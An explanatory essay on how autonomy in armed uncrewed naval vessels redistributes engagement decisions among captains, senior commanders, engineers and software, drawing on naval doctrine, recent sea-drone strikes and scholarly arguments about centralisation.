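# Who decides in an engagement at sea when the vessel is autonomous

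## Which decisions does an engagement at sea involve, and who makes them?

An engagement at sea is one use of force against a target, from the decision to attack until someone has assessed the weapon's effect. On a crewed warship, the captain and a few officers make most of the decisions in an engagement, within limits that more senior commanders have set. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a ship or boat with no one aboard, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or both. When a USV carries weapons, a person makes the captain's decisions remotely or before the vessel sails, or the software makes them.

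People disagree about whether autonomous vessels move authority up or down a navy's chain of command. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which decisions an engagement involves, and those decisions are easiest to see on a crewed ship.

### One engagement by a crewed frigate

In an invented example, two countries are at war, and a frigate from one is part of a group of four warships escorting tankers past the other's coast. The group's commander, a commodore, sails in a destroyer twenty miles away and answers to a fleet headquarters ashore. This line of superiors and subordinates, through which authority and orders pass, is the chain of command.

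The captain of the frigate already shares control of the ship with others in that chain. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025), the commodore is the "officer in tactical command", who may put different subordinates in charge of defence against aircraft, ships and submarines. Those subordinates may control different weapons aboard the same frigate, but only one commander at a time may control where the ship goes.

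Shortly before dawn, the frigate's helicopter detects a small, fast vessel on radar, forty nautical miles from the ship. An operator in the operations room, where the crew combine sensor data, decides that the echo is a real contact and reports it. Strictly, the engagement has not begun, but everything that follows depends on detection and identification, and military writers usually treat the whole process as one "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain.

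Then the warfare officer on watch, who runs the room, has to decide what the contact is, which is often the hardest step. According to NATO's doctrine, crews often struggle to identify a vessel with enough certainty to attack it, especially when it gives off no distinctive signals. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, attributes the mistake to overloaded people facing aircraft and gunboats at once. His account is in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

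The rules of engagement determine how certain the warfare officer must be. These are the orders that state when and against whom a force may use its weapons. Suppose that in this engagement they permit an attack on any enemy warship that two independent sources have identified, but forbid firing when a neutral vessel is close to the target. Fleet headquarters issued these rules under political direction. In an alliance, the rules may differ between ships in the same group, because nations can attach their own restrictions to the forces they lend.

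The helicopter crew see missile launchers on the deck of the boat, whose radio signals match those of an enemy type. Engagement authority is the power to order an attack on a particular target. The commodore holds it and has passed it to the four captains for surface targets within fifty miles, though a more cautious commodore might have kept it. The captain judges that the boat is making for the tankers and orders the attack. The warfare officer recommends one anti-ship missile because the gun cannot reach that far, and the captain agrees, keeping the other seven missiles for the rest of the passage. A sailor at a console fires the missile on the warfare officer's order.

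Reevaluation means checking, after someone has authorised an attack, whether it should continue, change or stop. For example, a missile flying a little below the speed of sound needs about four minutes to cover forty miles, and two minutes in, the helicopter might report another echo close to the target, possibly a fishing boat. The law sometimes requires an attacker to call off an attack, but the captain may also want to save a missile or switch to a more dangerous boat. Reevaluation is repeated whenever the tactical picture changes and before any second shot.

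The captain can act on the answer only if the missile has a data link through which the ship can turn it away, and many missiles have none. Work describes an American loitering weapon of the 1990s that was built to search an area for missile launchers. The Pentagon tested it successfully but decided not to field it because officials feared it would hit the wrong thing. He notes that a data link could have addressed that fear, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new vulnerability to attack.

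Suppose the second echo turns out to be the boat's own decoy, and the captain lets the missile continue. After the impact, the warfare officer judges whether the boat can still fight, is sinking, or has people in the water around it. The captain decides whether to fire again and reports to the commodore, who decides whether the group changes course.

Fleet headquarters normally plays almost no direct part in an engagement once it is under way. It shapes the engagement mostly through instructions it wrote days earlier. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) places engagements at the tactical level of war and assigns planning and coordination to a fleet's operations center, so that subordinates meet the enemy in good conditions.

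### Acting unless the superior objects

The captain in this example was awake and in the right room. Often the captain is not, so captains delegate decisions to subordinates within stated limits. Navies have their own form of delegation, in which the warfare officer announces an intended action and carries it out unless the captain objects. NATO and the Australian navy call this command by veto, and US doctrine calls it command by negation.

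The practice grew out of radar and guided weapons, according to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*. Before radar, a captain could follow a fight best from the bridge and sleep a few metres away. Radar and sonar produced more information than anyone could combine on a bridge, so the US Navy set up operations rooms during the Second World War. Aircraft and missiles then left so little time for decisions that no captain could stay available and well informed around the clock.

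The captain decides what authority to delegate and on what terms. According to the US Navy training text *Division Officer Training*, the captain designates in writing each officer who qualifies as "tactical action officer", the American counterpart of the warfare officer, and usually gives that officer authority to release weapons. The limits can be detailed. For example, an Australian warfare officer might answer a radio challenge from a foreign warship without asking first, provided the captain hears about it immediately afterwards. The officer's latitude grows as the ship brings its weapons to higher readiness. Whatever the captain has delegated, the warfare officer may always use force in self-defence and report it later.

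The arrangement suits defence best, because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. On the aircraft carrier *John C. Stennis*, the tactical action officer's main job was to defend the ship itself (Okerman 2019, *This is the TAO…*). When the ship is the attacker, there is usually more time, and captains keep more of the decisions for themselves. They never delegate the launch of long-range strike weapons to a warfare officer. For a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a target on land, headquarters develops and approves the whole mission, and the ship is responsible only for the missile's safe flight over water. In ballistic missile defence, headquarters tells the ship where to look, but the ship does the shooting, because the communications delay is too long for anyone ashore to do it accurately.

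Who makes a decision therefore depends on more than rank. The time available and who has the better picture of the situation matter at least as much. NATO applies the same logic to what it calls detailed control, in which the superior gives explicit orders for each action. It considers this suitable when restrictive rules of engagement require close monitoring, but advises commanders to avoid it when time is short or reports may not get through.

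Command by veto differs from mission command in that it needs a superior, in the room or on a circuit, who understands what the subordinate is about to do. If the circuit fails, the superior can no longer veto anything, and the decision is left to the subordinate's judgement. In mission command, superiors state the aim and the limits and leave the method to subordinates. In July 1940 Captain John Collins took the cruiser HMAS *Sydney* into the Battle of Cape Spada without telling his headquarters where he was or what he intended, and nobody had expected him to. That was mission command in practice, though nobody called it that, and it worked with the radio off. In both kinds of command, under NATO doctrine, a commander who delegates authority keeps overall responsibility.

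### What "autonomous" means for a weapon and for a ship

Machines have carried out parts of this sequence for decades. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on their own, under human supervision, to counter attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. These terms don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A naval mine may have a simple mechanism, but nobody supervises it once it is active.

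Someone programs Aegis, the American combat system that Australia's *Hobart*-class destroyers also carry, to fire or recommend firing when a threat meets certain parameters. The crew can then let it run and step in only to stop it, or they can require a person to act physically before any missile leaves the ship. In both cases, choosing what to program is also a decision, though it is easy to miss.

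The most widely used definitions of autonomy in weapons come from a US Department of Defense directive. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson, 2020) quotes the 2017 text. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

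The frigate's missile is semi-autonomous, since the captain chose the boat and the missile only homed in on it. The US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the early 1980s but never used it in combat. A crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship, and if it found nothing at the estimated range, it searched by radar the area that the ship could have reached in the meantime. CNAS classes this missile as autonomous because it selected the ship itself within an area that people had chosen.

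These labels depend on who selects the target, not on whether anyone can still stop the attack. Without a data link, the frigate's missile can't be recalled after launch, yet it is still semi-autonomous. Aegis in its automatic mode counts as autonomous, even though an officer can override it. Cherry and Johnson treat "semi-autonomous" and "in the loop" as the same thing, which is reasonable for the choice of target but misleading for what happens afterwards. In 2018, by contrast, China proposed that the term "lethal autonomous weapon" cover only systems that, among other things, nobody can terminate once they have started. Cherry and Johnson object that hardly any weapon a state would want to build meets that description.

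Work argues that people do not need to watch every step. One American air-dropped weapon releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles that a human has chosen, and each submunition finds a vehicle on its own within seconds. Keeping a person in the loop for each one would take 40 operators. US policy relies on senior officials to approve novel autonomous weapons and does not require a human in or on the loop throughout an engagement. Work's argument is strong when the gap between decision and impact is seconds. It weakens as the gap grows, because the facts behind the decision have more time to change. An armed vessel might patrol for weeks after a commander activates it.

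A ship complicates the question because, unlike a missile, it does many things at once. Scharre and Horowitz hold that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, still goes where the passenger tells it to. Frizell and Weir (2024) likewise argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that a single label for a warship is not useful unless the whole vessel is autonomous, because its systems will differ. A USV could cross an ocean and avoid every collision without anyone at the controls while an officer ashore approves each shot, or a person could steer a boat by remote control while its gun selects its own targets. News that a navy has an "autonomous ship" usually concerns the steering, which is not enough to establish who decides to fire.

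### The same frigate with no one aboard

Now take the crew off the frigate and leave everything else as it was. The commodore is still in the destroyer and headquarters still issues the rules of engagement, so their decisions keep their owners. The captain, the warfare officer and the operators are gone. These decisions no longer have one:

- whether the contact is an enemy warship, and whether the evidence is good enough for the rules of engagement;
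- whether to attack it now, later or not at all, under an authority that the commodore used to delegate to a captain;
- whether to veto an action that is about to happen, when there is no one in the room to hear of it and object;
- whether to fire in self-defence, a standing permission that exists largely to protect the lives of a crew;
- which weapon to use, how many to fire and how many to keep;
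- how to set the automation, and when to change the settings as the threat rises or falls;
- whether to continue, change or stop the attack while the missile is in flight, and whether to fire another;
- whether the target can still fight, and whether there are survivors in the water;
- whether events have moved so far from what the orders foresaw that somebody should ask for new ones.

The last of these is probably the easiest to overlook, since no weapon's manual mentions it. Frizell and Weir, writing about ships that keep a small crew, warn that designers who define an automated task too narrowly can hide a need for a person. A captain who questions the radar picture and calls the commodore is doing work that such a definition could leave out.

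A commander can make some of the decisions before the vessel sails, and an officer on another ship or ashore can make others by radio while the link works. The software makes the rest, even if all it does is hold fire.

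## What do armed uncrewed vessels do without a human today?

Armed uncrewed vessels can usually steer themselves for at least part of a voyage. There is far less evidence of them choosing targets by themselves, partly because navies and manufacturers publish a good deal about navigation but very little about who approves an attack.

### The Corsair strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three American sea drones packed with explosives entered the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, on the Strait of Hormuz, and blew up at a facility for maintaining ships and submarines. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the joint headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, described the attack in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), a 24-second video with a three-sentence caption. CENTCOM called it the first combat use of sea drones by American forces.

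That is true only of modern boats. In August 1944, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026), the US Navy prepared 54 radio-controlled landing craft, each carrying four tons of TNT, to blast obstacles off beaches in southern France. Operators in 27 other vessels steered them. The craft cleared paths at some beaches, though one explosion caused heavy casualties on an American submarine chaser. At other beaches most of the craft malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly shipping, apparently because there was no other way to stop them.

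The boats of 2026 were Corsairs, made by the Texan company Saronic. A Corsair is 24 feet long and can carry 1,000 pounds for more than 1,000 nautical miles. It is uncertain how much these three did on their own, because the design can be operated in several ways. The Jerusalem Post describes Corsairs as built to operate independently or in networked swarms, with a human operator in the loop through a data link. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that they can also coordinate an attack among themselves and navigate without radio contact or satellite positioning. But an operator could still drive a boat with all these capabilities by remote control.

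New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the boats closed in from different directions "under autonomous control". This is weak evidence because CENTCOM's caption contains nothing about how the boats were steered, and New Atlas also credits the strike to a Navy unit that, according to a defense official, did not run it.

Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes a video that cuts from overhead footage of the three boats to a view from the bow of one on its final approach to a dock that seems to hold a small submarine. That boat then exploded, so it almost certainly sent the bow footage by radio. At least one Corsair therefore had a working link until shortly before the explosion, and somebody could have been watching. That person may not have been able to steer the boat or turn it away, since a link that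 sends video doesn't necessarily receive orders.

People almost certainly chose the target before the boats set off. A dock does not move, so software can reach it by following a route, without judging whether it is hostile. If people did choose the target in advance, the strike was more like a Tomahawk mission against a target on land than like the frigate captain's decision about an unknown boat. Under the American definitions, the Corsairs would then count as semi-autonomous even if nobody touched the controls after launch. The submarine was hanging from a gantry at the dock, and an operator or the software might still have picked out the gantry as the exact point to hit in the last few seconds.

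CENTCOM has not named the person who approved the attack. According to The Aviationist (2026), a defense official told USNI News that CENTCOM conducted the operation directly, rather than the Navy or its Task Force 59. That task force, based in Bahrain, had introduced the Corsair to the region in March and used one in June to recover the crew of a crashed army helicopter. In 2024 a lieutenant commanded the task force's group that tested uncrewed boats at sea, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026), whereas CENTCOM has a four-star commander.

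So the headquarters that ran the strike was much more senior than the one that had been running the boats. This does not establish the rank of whoever gave the order, let alone who, if anyone, was at the controls. In December 2025, CENTCOM had set up its own squadron for one-way attack drones, Task Force Scorpion Strike, which may have been involved.

There is also no public account of how somebody judged the damage after the explosions and decided whether to attack again. The video ends at the explosions, but whatever was filming from overhead could have shown the damage after a boat had destroyed itself.

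Joshua Tallis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Military Times (2026) that there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of USVs for strikes. The episode is a very small sample, with three boats attacking one fixed target, and that target was about as easy for a machine to find as any in naval warfare.

### Ukraine's boats

Ukraine has much more experience. It has attacked Russian ships and harbours with explosive boats since 2022, and The Aviationist credits these attacks with forcing Russia to move large parts of its fleet out of occupied Crimea.

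For most of that campaign, Ukrainian operators have steered the boats over satellite links, watching video from cameras aboard. An operator can see the target during the final run and turn the boat away, which the frigate's captain could not do with a missile that had no data link. Remote control also depends on a connection that the enemy will try to jam.

The boats have since become more varied, and some of the newer weapons leave an operator less time. Ukraine has fitted boats with infrared-guided missiles, designed for fighter aircraft, to use against Russian aircraft. Someone points the missile at a target and it then homes in on the heat, so the boat's software does not have to choose the target. In October 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) showed a version of its Sea Baby boat with a machine-gun turret and said that artificial intelligence helped it distinguish friend from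 foe. A small team still drove the boat from a control station in a van. The software was taking on part of the warfare officer's job, but helping to recognise targets does not mean it was permitted to fire at them.

It is less clear who approves a Ukrainian attack. The SBU and Ukraine's military intelligence service have run many of the best-known operations, and neither belongs to the navy, so the authority to strike a warship may come from the head of an intelligence service instead of an admiral. That authority probably differs between a planned raid on a harbour and an attack on a helicopter that appears overhead, because the helicopter will usually be gone before an operator can get a general's permission.

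### Vessels that sail with a fleet

The attack at Bandar Abbas and most of Ukraine's raids used expendable boats. A vessel that accompanies warships for months is closer to the frigate with its crew removed. The manufacturer describes the vessel's navigation in detail, but the Navy has not disclosed whether it is armed. This is almost the reverse of what is public about the Corsairs.

In October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel, the first carrier group to do so. "Imagine having more guns out there," he told an army conference, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). An unnamed source identified the vessel as the 42-metre, 145-ton Seahawk. Its builder, Leidos, had already announced the deployment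 in September.

Cao's remark about guns may describe the Navy's ambitions more than this ship. Leidos delivered the Seahawk without weapons in 2021, mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not released details of the ship's current equipment. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* also treats the remark as a sign of where the Navy wants to go. Such a vessel can be armed. In 2021 another American USV, the *Ranger*, fired a large SM-6 missile from a modular launcher.

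According to Leidos, as reported in OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026), its vessel has shown that it can follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, go around restricted areas that someone has marked for it, stay under control through backup links when the main one fails, and keep to its route without GPS. These are roughly the jobs of a frigate's navigator and bridge watch. None of them involves weapons or any other work done in the operations room.

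The Straits Times, citing Leidos, reports that personnel from the *Roosevelt* operated the Seahawk during the summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii, but OKdiario reports that its sister vessel, the Sea Hunter, was the only one of its kind to take part. If the carrier's personnel also operate the Seahawk on deployment, they are in the same group as the commander they answer to. If the Seahawk were armed, that commander could approve each shot or let an officer on another ship do so, without involving anyone ashore. The Navy has begun to write rules for such choices, called "Delegated Autonomy Levels", but it has not published the level that applies to the Seahawk.

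Britain is planning vessels for a similar role. Thubron reports in *Crewless warship concept pushes autonomous naval warfare closer to reality* that the head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, expects the first uncrewed escorts to sail alongside its warships within two years. One candidate is a 75-metre design from the British arm of the shipbuilder Navantia, with no bridge or traditional crew quarters and with space for containers that could hold missiles or sensors. This is a company concept with no published price or building schedule, so it shows what industry hopes to sell. A more concrete step came when a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine fired an American heavyweight torpedo, as OKdiario notes. The crew can therefore be taken out of the launching vessel, but the launch does not show who would choose the target in war.

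Much of what outsiders know about Chinese armed USVs comes from exhibitions. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, a state-owned shipbuilder displayed the Orca, a 58-metre uncrewed warship designed to carry missiles, and in September 2025 the Chinese military paraded uncrewed boats through Beijing. Such displays give some idea of a ship's weapons but reveal almost nothing about its chain of command. Neither the Orca's size nor its builder's claims establish that the Chinese navy has decided to let such a ship fire by itself.

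### A person approves and the machine shoots

A demonstration reported in November 2026 gives the clearest division of labour between human and machine. The British arms company BAE Systems fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre fast boat that an Omani firm had built for a human crew. According to Naval Today, the company ran two scenarios. In one, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel on its own and chased it. In the other, a human operator identified a target as a threat and authorised an attack on that target only, and the system then aimed and fired a gun from about one kilometre. The gun mount is also called Seahawk but is unrelated to the American vessel.

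BAE says that the system scored direct hits at that distance, while a former Royal Marine working the same gun by hand had to approach to about 500 metres for comparable results and used more ammunition. These are the company's own figures, from a short trial with only one marksman for comparison. They are still plausible, since holding a gun steady on a fast boat in rough water is a control problem that machines usually handle well.

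The two scenarios matter more for the question of who decides. In the live firing, the person kept the decisions that belonged to the captain and the warfare officer, and the machine replaced the sailor at the console. In the patrol, the same system had already identified a threat without help when it reached the step where a person approved the firing. The designers had included that step, and nothing in the account suggests that it was technically necessary. A customer who wanted to remove it would need to trust the system's identification, and identifying a simulated threat is poor preparation for identifying a real one in a strait full of fishing boats. Naval Today does not give a false alarm rate.

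American engineers have described the same division, in which the machine would search and a person would decide on each target and when to engage it. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that develops ships and their weapons, tested a boat armed with a gun and missiles. The boat's cameras and infrared sensors automatically identify targets and alert an operator on a ship or ashore. The project's engineers wanted to automate enough of the sequence that people could cope with several threats at once.

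Human oversight gets harder when one person has several boats. In a demonstration for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, a single operator directed three USVs to swarm a target. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes this operator as "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop". The difference may be small for steering, but with weapons, an operator in the loop would have to approve each of the three attacks, while an operator on the loop would have to notice in time if one needed stopping.

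### The exception for self-defence

Admiral Gary Roughead, who led the US Navy from 2007 to 2011, expects people to keep making decisions about weapons, except in immediate self-defence. His view carries some weight because he has supported the technology. As head of the Navy, he welcomed a 2009 report by its own study group that urged it to make uncrewed systems part of the fleet.

It is a prediction about what navies will choose, though, and its exception could turn out to be large. Letting a USV shoot down an incoming missile would extend the old practice of automatic defence. But with no crew aboard, the USV would be defending only an expensive hull, its secrets, and perhaps the crewed ships nearby.

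A recent case shows how much "self-defence" might cover. CENTCOM told Military Times that two Iranian boats tried to seize an American Saildrone, a type of USV, in the Strait of Hormuz, and that US forces destroyed the boats. If the Saildrone had been armed and free to defend itself, its software might have had to decide whether preventing the seizure of a vessel with nobody aboard justified killing people. Boats that come alongside also leave more time to respond than a missile does, possibly enough to ask a human. For Roughead's exception to stay narrow, "immediate" would have to exclude cases like this one.

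Some parts of the Pentagon already want less human supervision. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, describes the need that the Corsair is supposed to meet as one for boats that can find, intercept and deter uncooperative vessels "with minimal human oversight". Deterring a vessel need not mean firing at it, and the phrase does not specify who would approve an attack.

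### Why the record is lopsided

The lack of documented cases in which a USV selected its own target at sea is only modest evidence that none has occurred, because navies have good reasons to publicise autonomous navigation and to keep targeting secret. According to MarineLink, Congress has wanted proof that USVs are useful before it pays for more of them. A long voyage without a collision is proof that anybody can check. But an enemy who knew how a vessel selects targets could try to deceive it, and one who knew whose approval it waits for could jam the link to that person.

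Better video of an attack would not settle whether a person steered the boat into the ship or the boat's software picked out the target, because the two can look identical from the air. The wreckage may not distinguish them either. An outsider would need the orders, the software settings and the record of what passed over the communications link, all of which belong to the navy that launched the boat.

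## Why would autonomy move decisions to higher commanders?

When a navy takes the captain off a ship, people further from the fight have to make some of the captain's decisions, and those people tend to be more senior. That is the short form of the case for an upward shift. In full it has four premises:

1. Someone must still decide which contacts count as targets and when an attack should stop.
2. With no officer aboard, people make those decisions before the vessel sails or from a distance.
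3. The people who approve the software, the limits of the mission and the rules for firing rank above a ship's captain.
4. The machine does whatever remains to be done at the moment of contact.

If all four hold, part of the captain's discretion, meaning the freedom to judge each case as it comes, moves up the chain of command and the rest moves into software. This could happen without anyone wanting it, even in a navy that praises its captains' initiative, because the navy would no longer send captains out with its vessels.

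It is hard to deny that someone must decide, because a vessel with no instruction about fishing boats will still either fire near one or hold fire, and whoever left the instruction out has settled the matter by accident. But a higher commander's decision is more general than a captain's. The frigate's captain judged one boat on one morning, while a commander who writes instructions beforehand makes a rule for every boat the vessel might meet, which leaves less for anyone to decide later. Some of the captain's judgements may disappear altogether. If headquarters decides that protecting an empty vessel doesn't justify killing anyone and forbids it to return fire, that rule replaces a judgement that captains used to make case by case.

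The premise about distance is true, but a person who decides from a distance need not be more senior. In the frigate example, the commodore is only twenty miles away and could give the console to a lieutenant. Approving a target by radio, as the operator did in BAE Systems' trial, requires a screen and a link, and higher rank does not make someone better at it.

The question is therefore mostly about seniority. Senior people could take over the captain's decisions by making choices earlier, while engineers design the software and staffs plan the mission. They could also watch the fight on live video and intervene, or hold a formal power to approve the weapon before anyone may use it. These routes have different causes, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Better radios would let senior people watch and intervene with or without autonomy, and a new regulation could quickly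 remove the power of approval.

### Design and planning

On the crewed frigate, the warfare officer judged whether the evidence satisfied the rules of engagement. Software for this job typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a contact counts as hostile.

Suppose that, at a given setting, a program correctly flags 95% of enemy missile boats and wrongly flags 1% of other vessels. In a busy strait, where 10 of every 1,000 contacts are enemy boats, it flags nine or ten of them and about ten innocent vessels, so roughly half the vessels it flags are innocent. In waters that merchant ships have abandoned, where 500 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, it flags 475 enemy boats and five other vessels. A setting that is reasonable in those waters is therefore reckless in the strait. A captain on the spot would know which conditions applied. Without a captain aboard,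 someone has to choose the setting and the area in advance, and that choice partly determines how many innocent crews the navy is prepared to attack by mistake.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects officials in the capital to get involved in choices like these. Her essay for the Lieber Institute, *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), describes how a military might build software that respects the laws of war. Officials would first identify the law that applies. Data scientists, lawyers and military operators would then train an algorithm on the facts that matter under that law, and military lawyers would interpret its output for the commander. Her example is a program that predicts how dangerous a civilian internee is. The Geneva rules let a military intern only people who pose a serious threat to security, so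 the designers would have to agree on which features, such as past hostile acts, age or tribal relationships, indicate such a threat.

In Deeks's account, agencies in Washington today usually agree only on which body of law applies. Soldiers and their lawyers in the field decide which facts matter in a particular targeting or detention case, and whether those facts meet the legal standard. Anyone who turns that analysis into code has to answer both questions before the system deploys, when the State and Justice Departments can still claim a role in the discussion. Officials from several departments have taken part in such decisions before, when the tools or the legal questions were new and controversial, as they would be for a warship that chose its own targets. Under President Obama, agencies needed approval from a range of officials before they carried out cyber operations, and lawyers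 from several departments helped decide which Guantanamo detainees to keep holding.

Of the arguments for the upward shift, Deeks's gives the clearest mechanism, but it is a forecast, and she lists reasons why it might fail. American weapons reviews have traditionally involved only military lawyers, the armed forces may refuse to share the work, and the agencies might never agree on which features to include. Even then, she expects more people inside the Defense Department to take part than do now. But the people who gain influence in her account are largely lawyers and civil servants, in the State Department for example, who are not a navy captain's superior officers. Her argument therefore supports centralisation, but only partly supports the idea that authority moves to higher commanders.

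McFarland (2016) raises the same doubt more sharply in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*. McFarland argues that legal problems arise when people program a system to "make decisions" that the law regulates, because control of those decisions, and responsibility for them, then passes from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. A machine "decides", in McFarland's sense, when its computer starts an action according to its program, without waiting for an operator's command. The argument does not cover remotely piloted drones, because a person still controls their critical functions.

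McFarland cites Hydra, an uncrewed submersible mothership that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was considering in 2013. It would launch smaller drones into the air and the water. If such a vessel carried armed drones and released them whenever it detected an enemy warship, then on McFarland's account the decision to attack would lie with the engineers who defined what an enemy warship sounds like and the commander who chose where to leave the mothership. The engineers might be civilians at a contractor, with no military rank, and the commander might be a fleet admiral or the captain of the ship that dropped it off. So we can know that a decision belongs to those who "develop and deploy", and therefore when they make it and what their job is, without knowing how senior they are.

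Senior approval may also settle less than it appears to. McFarland explains that engineers train some systems on examples, and because real situations always differ from those examples, such systems make errors that nobody programmed into them. An admiral who approves trained software can set the limits within which it operates but can't know exactly which boats it will attack, so some of the decisions the captain used to make are no longer made by any person.

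The Pentagon seems to want to manage the technology from nearer the top. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed systems in mid-2026. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal document set near-term deadlines for it in December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These moves are fairly good evidence of who will shape the design of such weapons, but poor evidence of who will order attacks. A portfolio manager oversees programmes and does not send boats into battle. Depending on the authority it receives, a new command might prepare forces for other commanders or fight with them itself.

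### Live video and the "tactical general"

Senior officers have often used a good communications link to take over a junior officer's job. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who watched footage from a Predator drone for two hours. Once he was satisfied that insurgents were using a group of houses, he ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. A battalion commander in Iraq told Singer that four generals had told him where to position his units during a single battle. A brigadier general ordered a special operations captain four levels below him to put individual soldiers in particular places during a hunt for an escaped insurgent.

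The general with the Predator footage had a decent case for doing a junior officer's work, since he would have to answer for any civilian deaths and nobody knew his intentions better than he did. But his own work went undone in the meantime. Video can also mislead the person watching it. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live footage of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Delay was another problem. One Air Force officer described information that could have saved lives waiting six hours in somebody's email queue.

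Supporters of networked warfare had predicted that linking every soldier and machine would give junior leaders more initiative. Singer makes a good case that this prediction often failed. But his evidence is mostly anecdotes from interviews, and people are less likely to tell stories about a general who watched the screen and left the captain alone, so his examples show that senior officers intervene but not how often.

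Singer traces the habit to before drones. He writes that generals in England began sending daily plans to the front after the telegraph arrived during the Crimean War of 1853–56. In 1975, when American forces tried to rescue the cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene received so many orders and so much advice from Washington that he eventually turned off his radios. Singer gives each episode only a sentence or two, so they are more useful as illustrations than as historical accounts.

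Even if every detail is right, these cases show the effect of communication rather than autonomy. No machine chose a target in the Crimea or off Cambodia. The officers whom headquarters overruled were present and doing their jobs, so their absence can't have been why headquarters intervened. The Predator is closer to an uncrewed vessel, but its crew flew it by remote control from Nevada, and the general could see what they saw. The cases support the claim that senior commanders tend to use whatever communication link they have. Testing whether removing a crew adds to this tendency would require comparing a crewed ship with an uncrewed one on the same network, and none of Singer's examples allows that.

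The strike on Bandar Abbas has a similar weakness as evidence that autonomy moves decisions to higher commanders. CENTCOM ran it directly, but a senior headquarters would probably have kept control of a strike on a facility inside an enemy's naval base whatever the weapon.

More autonomy could even reduce the temptation that live video gives senior commanders to intervene. A remotely controlled boat needs a constant link, which also carries the video. An autonomous boat can operate without one, which is much of its appeal to a navy that expects jamming. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States needs such weapons partly because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If the vessel is out of contact, no admiral can intervene during the attack, and the choices people made during design and planning matter more. Control through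 those earlier choices is therefore to some extent a substitute for intervention during the attack.

When a link does work, headquarters meets less resistance with an uncrewed vessel than it did with the *Mayaguez* commander, because nobody aboard can turn off the radio, or look out of the window and report that an order makes no sense. A remote operator can still object, but may see no more than headquarters does.

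*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020), by an Italian officer and a scholar of military ethics and leadership, is the fullest attempt to extend this history to autonomous weapons. It uses the "OODA loop", an American colonel's model of combat in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up every step except deciding. They argue that decisions will still need human judgement and will become more centralised, because forces are dispersed, time is short and distant leaders can see the whole battlefield. Leaders may also come to treat software that recommends options as an oracle and stop consulting their staffs.

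They contrast the German 7th Panzer Division's advance across France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division's march through Iraq in 2003. The German division had wide freedom of decision, which its headquarters could hardly have taken away with the technology of the time, whereas the Marines' entire chain of command watched their march from afar. They add that in Afghanistan the commander of the whole theatre often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

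Simonetti and Tripodi concede, however, that the Marine division had freedom in 2003 because its superiors chose to allow it. The network made close control possible but did not require it. Their point about time is also an argument against centralisation. If an engagement lasts seconds, referring it to a distant headquarters uses up some of that time, and if it lasts microseconds, as one general they quote predicted, no human of any rank can take part.

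Simonetti and Tripodi's argument works better if it covers two kinds of decision. Political and senior military leaders would decide whether to fight and within what limits, while machines would control the tactical actions, as Simonetti and Tripodi expect when information is poor. The officers in between would lose authority to both. Simonetti and Tripodi suggest that this middle level of command, between strategy and tactics, might disappear or be bypassed. They draw mostly on land warfare and don't test these claims, but the result is close to the divided discretion expected from the four premises. At sea, the commodore could lose authority along with the captain.

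### Approval by senior officials

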